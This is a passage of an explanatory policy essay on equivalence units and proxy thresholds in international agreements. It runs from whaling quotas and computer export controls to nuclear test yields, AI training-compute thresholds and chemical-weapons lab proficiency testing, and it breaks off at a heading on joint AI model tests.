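Many climate scientists object that no single number can make methane and carbon dioxide interchangeable. Steady methane emissions hold the temperature roughly level after some decades, while steady carbon dioxide emissions keep raising it. New Zealand, where livestock produce much of the country's emissions, responded in 2019 by setting a separate target for methane from farming and waste. Ozone negotiators had done the same for halons, and separate targets make sense wherever the exchange rate between two things is in dispute.

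### The blue whale unit

In 1932, whaling companies in the Antarctic were producing so much whale oil that its price had collapsed. They formed a cartel and invented the blue whale unit to share out production. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks, or six sei whales, because each gave roughly the same amount of oil. The whaling nations later adopted the unit for conservation, and the International Whaling Commission used it to set Antarctic quotas until 1972. For years the quota was about 16,000 units.

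The unit was a fair measure of oil, but conservation depended on how many whales of each species survived. Suppose the fleets kill 8,000 blue whales and 16,000 fin whales in one season, and 2,000 blue whales and 28,000 fin whales in a later one. The official figure is 16,000 units in both seasons, even though the blue whale catch has fallen by three quarters because the whales are disappearing.

A pooled quota also encouraged whalers to take the largest animals first. One blue whale counted the same against the quota as six sei whales and yielded as much oil, but a crew had to chase, kill and tow only one animal instead of six. At first, all the fleets shared one quota and the season closed once they had filled it, so a captain who spared a blue whale was leaving it for a competitor. The number of catcher boats grew from 129 to 263 in five years. When blue whales grew scarce, the fleets moved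 on to fin whales and then to sei whales, but gunners still had good reason to shoot any remaining blue whale they came across.

In 1963, a committee of scientists appointed by the commission recommended banning the killing of blue and humpback whales, limiting the catch of fin whales to 7,000, and abolishing the blue whale unit. The whaling nations refused. Blue and humpback whales were protected within a few years, but the commission did not set separate quotas for each species until 1972.

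The unit was only part of the problem. Delegates spent years arguing over whether to set the catch limit at 14,500 or 15,000 units while their scientists recommended 10,000 or 11,000, and even a perfect unit would not have made the higher limits safe. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that agreeing on a measurement is progress in itself. The whaling nations shared a unit that everybody understood, and it made the yearly bargain simple enough to repeat while obscuring its effect on the whales.

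ODPs avoided this problem because they measure the harm that the treaty exists to prevent, and because all the substances act on one ozone layer. Cutting CFC-11 emissions by a tonne therefore makes up for releasing a tonne of CFC-12, whereas sparing a sei whale does nothing for the blue whale population.

### Measuring computers for export control

Governments have used units of equivalence for computers since the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s, their joint committee, CoCom, rated machines by "processing data rate", measured in millions of bits per second. In the 1990s, these governments moved to composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

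That unit lasted until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, explained the unit's faults in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Exporters found the figure hard to calculate. It included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for video and sound, so it could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two. It also rated clusters of ordinary processors as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which the government considered more important for national security.

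The replacement was adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, and multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. At a peak speed of one trillion such operations per second, a vector machine scores 0.9 WT, above the control level of 0.75, while an ordinary cluster scores 0.3 WT, below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 factor a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of applications. Policy also shaped the control level, since officials saw little point in restricting performance that China had already reached with off-the-shelf clusters.

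Forty states, including Russia, agreed on this unit in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body that coordinates export controls. Rivals can therefore share a measure of computing, though China was not a member and each state applied the measure through its own law.

The 2006 reform solved the problem of its day, but it dropped short-number operations from the formula because these added work with "no offsetting benefit to national security". AI training later turned out to consist almost entirely of such operations. A chip designed for AI can perform more than ten times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones, and the 2006 formula leaves out nearly all of that performance.

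### Total processing performance

The United States now rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), and the rule in Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the main entry for them in October 2023. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers, and if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

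Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from changing the score by advertising a different number format. A chip generally needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it packs a lot of performance into a small area. The area test exists because a buyer could otherwise assemble many small chips that each score below 4,800.

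TPP takes no account of memory or of the links between chips. Published figures for four Nvidia chips show how much this leaves out:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Link to other chips, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it produces. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H100 can read them at most 48 times per second (3,350 ÷ 70) and an H20 57 times, although the H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading for all of them. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule,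 and the US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025.

Links between chips matter most in training, which spreads a single job over thousands of chips. An earlier American rule, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both high performance and fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that reduced traffic between them, so limiting link speed may hinder training less than the rule's drafters had hoped.

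The present rules make up for some of these omissions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits seem to follow products already on sale, since AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau names as a qualifying chip, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must check samples from each shipment. The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that same product the seller has shipped to American customers. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so this is equivalent to a limit on the number of chips.

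On 19 November 2026, the number of chips in use became a separate test for export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two chips count the same even though the H200 has over 40 per cent more memory bandwidth.

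A standard also has to specify which chips to add together. The 2022 US definition of a supercomputer set a minimum performance within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). An operator might have avoided the definition by spreading the machine over a larger space. The November rule counts all the chips in "linked data centers" that share work, regardless of location.

TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't account for how long the chips run. Running at 40 per cent of their peak, 750 H100s would need about eight months to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. A customer who stays under the threshold can still train such a model by taking longer.

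### Could an agreement count chips as the ozone treaty counts gases?

Adding up the TPP of different chips would be easy. Exporters applying for American licences already do this for every chip in the application, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. Parties could declare production, imports and exports, much as they do for CFCs. But CFC limits apply to a year's supply and chips work for years, so parties would also have to carry forward the existing stock and subtract the chips they retire. Production would be comparatively easy to monitor because very few factories can make the most advanced chips.

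The US government came close to setting national allowances with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have limited most other countries to 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, but set no limit for the United States itself. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it this November.

A single pool of TPP would probably repeat the whalers' mistake. If a treaty allowed each party one billion TPP, a party could hold about 63,000 H100s or 422,000 H20s. The H20s would cost far more and use far more electricity, but they would have eight times the total memory bandwidth, and a government that mainly wanted to run models for millions of users might well choose them. Any party with a fixed allowance will look for the chip with the most value per counted unit, which will be one that is strong in ways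 the unit doesn't measure.

Chips differ from ozone-depleting chemicals in deeper ways. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage wherever somebody releases it, and two tonnes do twice as much, but a thousand chips in one building can train a model that the same number spread across a thousand offices cannot. Better software also gets more out of the same chip every year, while CFC-12 doesn't grow more destructive with time. And an ODP measures harm, whereas TPP measures capacity, most of which goes to harmless work. In that respect TPP resembles the whalers' barrels of oil.

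Parties could solve part of this problem by capping TPP and memory bandwidth separately, without converting one into the other, as the ozone negotiators did with halons and CFCs. They would still have to agree on how to weight each chip. By published estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of around 12,500, about four fifths of an H100's. If its software limits the chip's performance in practice, China would want weights based on measured performance, while the United States could insist on the theoretical peak because software improves.

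The Montreal Protocol's reporting method limits the damage from doubtful weights. Its parties supply data on their production and trade, and the official levels are calculated from those data, according to OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from the UNEP branch that helps countries comply. States could likewise declare their chips by model and number, then correct the totals if a weight later proved wrong, without counting the chips again.

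## Thresholds that limit one thing by measuring another

Many agreements limit a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the parties care about but can't measure. A chip's total processing performance is one such proxy. Anyone can calculate it from the chip's specifications, but governments worry about the AI that somebody might train on the chip. In the imagined drone treaty, wingspan stands in for range because satellites can show an aircraft's wingspan but not how far it flies. Suppose one country's drones can fly 1,000 kilometres with a ten-metre wingspan, and the other's can fly 2,000. A ban on longer wingspans would then allow the second country twice the range, and both governments might sign without knowing this.

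### Magnitude 4.75

By 1960, negotiators on nuclear testing had argued for two years over whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In February, the United States proposed to ban underground tests only if they produced a seismic magnitude above 4.75. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* describes this as an attempt to bypass the controversy over verification by banning only the tests that a monitoring system could detect.

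What mattered to the governments was an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Magnitude measures the waves that reach distant instruments. For P waves, which travel fastest and pass through the Earth's interior, seismologists calculate it as

m = log(A ÷ T) + C

where A is the size of the ground's movement, T is the time one wave takes to pass, and C corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so waves ten times as large add one unit. To get from magnitude to yield, they need a second formula, which they fit to explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, give three of these, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

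| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| American formula of 1960: m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 19 kilotons | 5.35 |
| Nevada test site, published 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons | 5.68 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons | 6.08 |

American experts therefore believed that their proposal would allow tests of up to about 19 kilotons. It would actually have allowed about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviet Union later developed. The same numerical limit would have held Soviet tests to a quarter of the size of American ones. The Soviet Union accepted the figure of 4.75 that March, before it had conducted any underground nuclear tests.

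The difference arises because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Nobody could have derived the Soviet formula in 1960, and even the American one rested on very little data, since only two of eight underground explosions in Nevada in 1958 had produced usable seismic records.

An early hint that explosions of the same size could produce seismic waves of different strengths in different places came in March 1960. Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and Soviet officials reported waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept the Soviet claim without supporting details, but Richards and Zavales find it consistent with what seismologists now know. The United States got similar evidence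 in December 1961, when a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico produced larger waves than a 5-kiloton one had in Nevada.

The two delegations also disagreed over how to calculate magnitude. Stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion receive unusually weak waves. The Americans included those readings in their averages, and the Soviet side wanted to leave them out. Including them lowered the magnitude assigned to a 5-kiloton explosion. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, many more earthquakes then resembled a 5-kiloton bomb, which strengthened the American case for more inspections. The United States dropped the 4.75 threshold in 1962 because magnitude was too difficult to determine, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

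### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, set its limit in yield instead. It barred both countries from testing weapons above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This removed the unequal burden, because the limit allowed the same size of explosion at any test site. But each country still had to estimate the other's yields from seismic magnitudes, so an error in the conversion could now make a permitted test look like a violation.

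Seismology had little influence on the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit for nuclear tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three limits. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first.

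Under the later formulas, a Soviet test at exactly the legal limit has a magnitude of

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 ≈ 6.08

An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so Y ≈ 470 kilotons

A legal test would therefore look more than three times too large. The US government had reason to expect such errors because it had already made one. In 1965, it set off an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island, where the rock also carries P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

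When the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made false alarms much more likely.

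In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) calculated that the government should have subtracted about 0.45 from the magnitudes of Soviet tests at the Kazakhstan site, instead of 0.2. They reached this figure both from surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens, and from the arrival times of P waves, which the rock slows as well as weakens. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of around 6.2. With Evernden and Marsh's version of the Nevada formula, log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, that magnitude gives a yield of about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the government's and 173 with theirs. They thought that local rock or a small error in the formula could explain why the last figure was still above the 150-kiloton limit, though they couldn't exclude a few tests slightly over it.

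From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Supporters of these accusations considered the correction itself scandalous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and had thereby explained away tests of around 300 kilotons. That view is hard to reconcile with the Alaskan explosion, an American test of known yield, which the uncorrected formula overstated almost fourfold.

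Officials also misdescribed the random error. American estimates were good to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300, as if the Soviet Union could exploit the whole range to cheat. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower. It had the same chance of being measured at 600 or higher, and no Soviet planner would have wanted to risk such a reading. Random error also shrinks when analysts combine independent methods. If n methods are each good to within a factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5.

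Averaging cannot correct a conversion that is wrong for the whole site. Calibration can, if one side discloses the true yield of a few explosions and the other compares them with its own readings. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of data on two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Several senators were unwilling to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates, and the data that could have settled their doubts would not be available until the treaty was ratified. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

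Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mostly on disputes in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. They point out that the institutions that judged whether such treaties were verifiable also opposed further limits. Paine was not neutral either, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a complete ban. Still, the argument over conversion lasted a decade after scientists had the means to settle most of it.

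### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Ronald Reagan asked to renegotiate the treaty around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The estimate depends on the surrounding rock, and near 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes it by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also requires preparation at the site, so it cannot measure a secret test.

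In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's explosions with on-site equipment, and seismologists recorded both explosions from a distance. At the Nevada test, the American on-site method, CORRTEX, gave 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, while Soviet seismologists put the yield at 140. The CORRTEX readings were above the treaty's limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported an apparent American violation. But the US government claimed an accuracy of only about 30 per cent for CORRTEX, so the readings were compatible with a legal test.

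*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used four stations within 750 kilometres of the site to measure a wave that travels through the Earth's crust instead of its deep interior. The Nevada formula for that wave gave 118 kilotons. A 118-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan should have a P-wave magnitude of about 6.0, which the Nevada formula for P waves would convert to roughly 370 kilotons. Using the crustal wave therefore removed most of the error. However, the US government refused to publish the official yield, so outsiders could not check the 118-kiloton estimate.

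Neither method was clearly better, and the experiment was more useful for calibration. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), on-site measurements, better knowledge of Soviet geology and new methods of analysis had all led American experts to lower their estimates of past Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major violation and found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches of doubtful military value. It also thought the earlier uncertainty had justified asking for stricter verification, so it did not consider the whole dispute baseless.

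Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. It lets each side inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons, and measure any test above 50 kilotons with on-site equipment and seismic stations inside the other country. These lower thresholds make the main limit harder to evade. To hide a 300-kiloton test, a country would have to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons, since anything larger would bring inspectors who could discover how it was hidden. The committee estimated that digging a cavity large enough to muffle such a test would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

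According to FAS, the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the success of the 1988 experiment. In *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*, Boren (1990) had warned that with any delay the United States might miss a chance to monitor a Soviet test. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

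### Training compute in law

For AI, the quantity that matters is what a model can do, and the usual proxy is training compute. The rule of thumb from earlier, six operations per parameter per token, comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

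6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of models in this category have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model trained with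 as much compute as Llama is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Neither law bans training a model above its threshold.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, because idle parameters perform no operations. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion would wrongly give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it.

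DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests the company ran, although Llama had used more than eleven times the compute and came out only five months earlier. A treaty that set the same compute limit for every developer would have allowed quite different levels of ability, much as a seismic limit of magnitude 4.75 would have allowed different explosive yields in Kazakhstan than at sites with different rock.

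### What the count misses

The rule of thumb covers only the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns from existing text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. According to a chart xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in 2025, reinforcement learning used about as much compute as the first stage, so a regulator who relied on the rule of thumb would have missed about half the total.

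Californian law counts compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, and the preamble to the EU law counts any compute meant to improve a model before release. Even when all of this is counted, a small amount of extra compute can have a large effect. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, using about 147,000 chip-hours on top of the 2.8 million that V3 had taken. The score on an American mathematics competition rose from 39 to 80 per cent, but the total compute rose by only about 5 per cent, too little for any threshold in FLOP to sensibly separate the two models.

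Training compute also doesn't measure the computing a model uses to answer a question. A model can work on a problem for longer, or attempt it many times and choose the best answer. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of a set of visual puzzles on one setting and 88 per cent on another that used 172 times as much computing. Its training compute was the same in both cases. This extra computing matters more when a government or criminal group has one valuable problem to solve than it does for a chatbot with millions of users, few of whom would pay for it.

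Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, can leave far more computing uncounted. As worded, the EU preamble would include the computing used to produce the teacher's answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also directly covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Applying that rule requires knowing where the student's training data came from, which a count of operations can't show.

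### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance was falling about threefold a year. In a December 2025 paper, Ho and others compared models across many benchmarks and estimated a faster decline.

Take threefold and sixfold as a slow case and a fast one. After two years, the gain is 3² = 9 in the slow case and 6² = 36 in the fast one. A model as able as one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then need

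10²⁵ ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²⁵ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Conversely, a developer who stopped just short of 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now would get a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today in the slow case, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ in the fast case. The latter figure exceeds California's current threshold, so two years of efficiency gains can outweigh the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

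These rates are averages and may overstate what a small developer can do, because some of the new techniques help mainly in very large training runs. The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, however.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, though hardly any existed when European legislators settled on that number in late 2023. A regulator short of staff will want to raise the threshold so that it covers only the newest models, which fits the definition of a frontier model as one of the most capable at a given time. But if a frontier model is one capable enough to be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to come down, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute.

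### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, accepted much of this the same year but still wanted to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. A compute threshold also exempts the thousands of firms whose models fall far below it.

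Outsiders can also check a company's training compute against its hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it has had them, can therefore calculate the most compute it could have used for training without seeing its code.

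The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. They estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would prevent anyone from training an equally capable model by the same method. They chose low thresholds because, as they concede, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. To slow the growth in what models trained below the thresholds can do, they would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

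A ban based on compute depends on the conversion from compute to ability much more than a threshold that only triggers tests, because mistakenly banning a harmless model deprives everyone of its use, while testing it only takes some of the developer's time and money. The 1990 nuclear protocol used both kinds of threshold, with low ones that only brought inspectors and a high one above which a nuclear test was illegal. The argument for a compute ban is that testing comes too late if the finished model is itself the danger, and someone who shares that fear may reasonably accept a crude proxy. For the risks that most governments now discuss, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, a low compute threshold followed by tests would waste less and probably miss fewer dangerous models.

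Someone has to be able to change any threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the treaty takes effect.

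Legislatures tend to resist this kind of delegation. When the nuclear protocol allowed a joint US-Soviet commission to change its technical provisions, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked for assurances that any change essential to monitoring or security would come back to the Senate for approval. An automatic schedule for lowering the threshold would avoid repeated votes, but the parties would have to assume a rate of gain in advance. If they divided a threshold of 10²⁵ by three every year and the true gain was sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

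Parties could instead recalibrate, as the superpowers did in 1988, by testing a few models whose training compute their developers had declared. Some developers would dislike this, since rivals could infer from a result far above the average that the developer had found a better method. The calibration would also go out of date. The rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves much as it did in 1988, but a conversion from compute to ability might hold for only a year. To make the next one, the parties would need tests that both of them trusted.

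## Test methods that give different laboratories the same result

A treaty can depend on a test only if laboratories in rival countries get the same result from it. Chemists have worked on this problem for far longer than AI researchers, and they have separate terms for several things that can go wrong.

Suppose a bottle of drinking water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre. A laboratory measures it three times in one morning, with the same chemist and instrument, and gets 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1. A second laboratory, in another country, does the same and gets 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1. Both laboratories have good repeatability, which is how closely results agree under unchanged conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree between different laboratories, people and instruments, and here it is poor because the two laboratories' results differ by about 2 micrograms per litre.

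The second laboratory needs to calibrate its instrument, which means comparing the instrument's readings with known values. It can buy a reference material, a stable, uniform sample whose contents a standards institute has certified. If the instrument reads 12 micrograms for water certified to contain 10, the laboratory knows to lower its readings by a sixth. Every result will still have a measurement uncertainty, a range that probably contains the true value. A reading of 10.4, give or take 1, doesn't establish that the water exceeds a limit of 10.

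Construct validity is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. This is hardly a problem when testing for lead, but a mathematics exam full of long word problems in English may partly measure how well candidates read English. Laboratories could reproduce the exam's scores perfectly without noticing the flaw.

Repeating a test many times in one place does little for reproducibility. Statisticians split the total scatter between laboratories into two parts:

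s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Here s_r is the scatter of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L is the scatter between the laboratories' true averages. With s_r = 0.3 and s_L = 1.2, the total scatter is √(0.09 + 1.44), or about 1.24. If every laboratory averages nine repeats, the scatter within each falls from 0.3 to 0.1, but the total only falls to 1.20. To reduce the total much further, the laboratories have to find out what they are doing differently.

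### Finland prepares for a treaty

In 1972, Finland told the disarmament conference in Geneva that it would develop a national capacity to detect chemical weapons, which an international body might one day use. No such body existed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. The chemist Jorma Miettinen led the project at the University of Helsinki. His team made small amounts of nerve agents and related chemicals, recorded how each behaved in common laboratory instruments, and from 1977 published the results in a series known to specialists as the Blue Books.

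One of these instruments, the gas chromatograph, separates chemicals by how long each takes to travel through a long, narrow tube. That time depends on the tube and the heating, so a figure in minutes from Helsinki is of little use in Moscow. Chemists get round this by sending a series of reference chemicals through the same tube and working out where the unknown one falls between them:

I = 100 × [n + (t − tₙ) ÷ (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ)]

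The reference chemicals here are hydrocarbons with n and n + 1 carbon atoms, and t is the time each substance takes. Suppose in one laboratory the hydrocarbon with eight carbons takes 6.0 minutes, the one with nine takes 8.0, and the unknown takes 6.4. Its index is 100 × (8 + 0.4 ÷ 2.0) = 820. In a laboratory with a slower instrument, the times might be 9.0, 12.0 and 9.6 minutes, which also gives 820. Both chemists can look up 820 in the same published list. They then confirm the match with a second technique, such as mass spectrometry, which breaks up the molecules and weighs the pieces.

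Laboratories can apply the same published method differently, so from 1989 the Finnish team organised interlaboratory comparisons. Laboratories in several countries received identical samples to which the organisers had added chemicals. In the first of four rounds, each laboratory used its own procedures. The results were uneven, and much of the problem came from sample preparation rather than the instruments.

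Sarin, for example, breaks down in damp soil, so an inspector who arrives weeks later may find only an acid it leaves behind. This acid does not pass properly through a gas chromatograph unless the chemist first converts it into something more volatile. A laboratory that skips the conversion can report the sample as clean even if its instrument is excellent. Later rounds tested common procedures, and in 1994 the team published a manual of recommended ones.

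### What a failed test costs

The Finnish project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994. The international staff preparing for the convention turned the comparison exercises into official proficiency tests, which began in 1996. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, now holds them about twice a year. Only "designated" laboratories may analyse samples that inspectors send away from a site. To be designated, a laboratory must do well in the tests and have formal accreditation for its quality controls.

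Each laboratory gets samples of material such as soil or water, with a few relevant chemicals added at low concentrations and often something like diesel oil to obscure them. It has 15 days to identify the chemicals and send in the supporting data. A laboratory that identifies all of them with adequate evidence gets an A, one that misses a single chemical gets a B, and missing more brings lower grades. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the whole test, even if it identifies all the others correctly.

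This scoring penalizes a false alarm much more than a missed chemical. In a real inspection, a false alarm could lead to a government being accused of a crime it didn't commit. Laboratories also only have to identify the chemicals present, not measure how much there is of each, which makes it easier for them to agree.

To keep its designation, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend it and send it no real samples until its results improve. A laboratory that has to qualify from the beginning needs three good results in a row, which takes at least a year. The tests are hard enough that the OPCW has suspended laboratories fairly regularly, including experienced ones in rich countries. Real samples go to at least two designated laboratories, so no government has to rely on a single laboratory's result.

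All this depends on the organisers knowing what they put in the samples. Nobody knows the true ability of an AI model in that way, so when two institutes get different scores for the same model, they have no known correct value to show which of them was right.

### Joint tests of AI models

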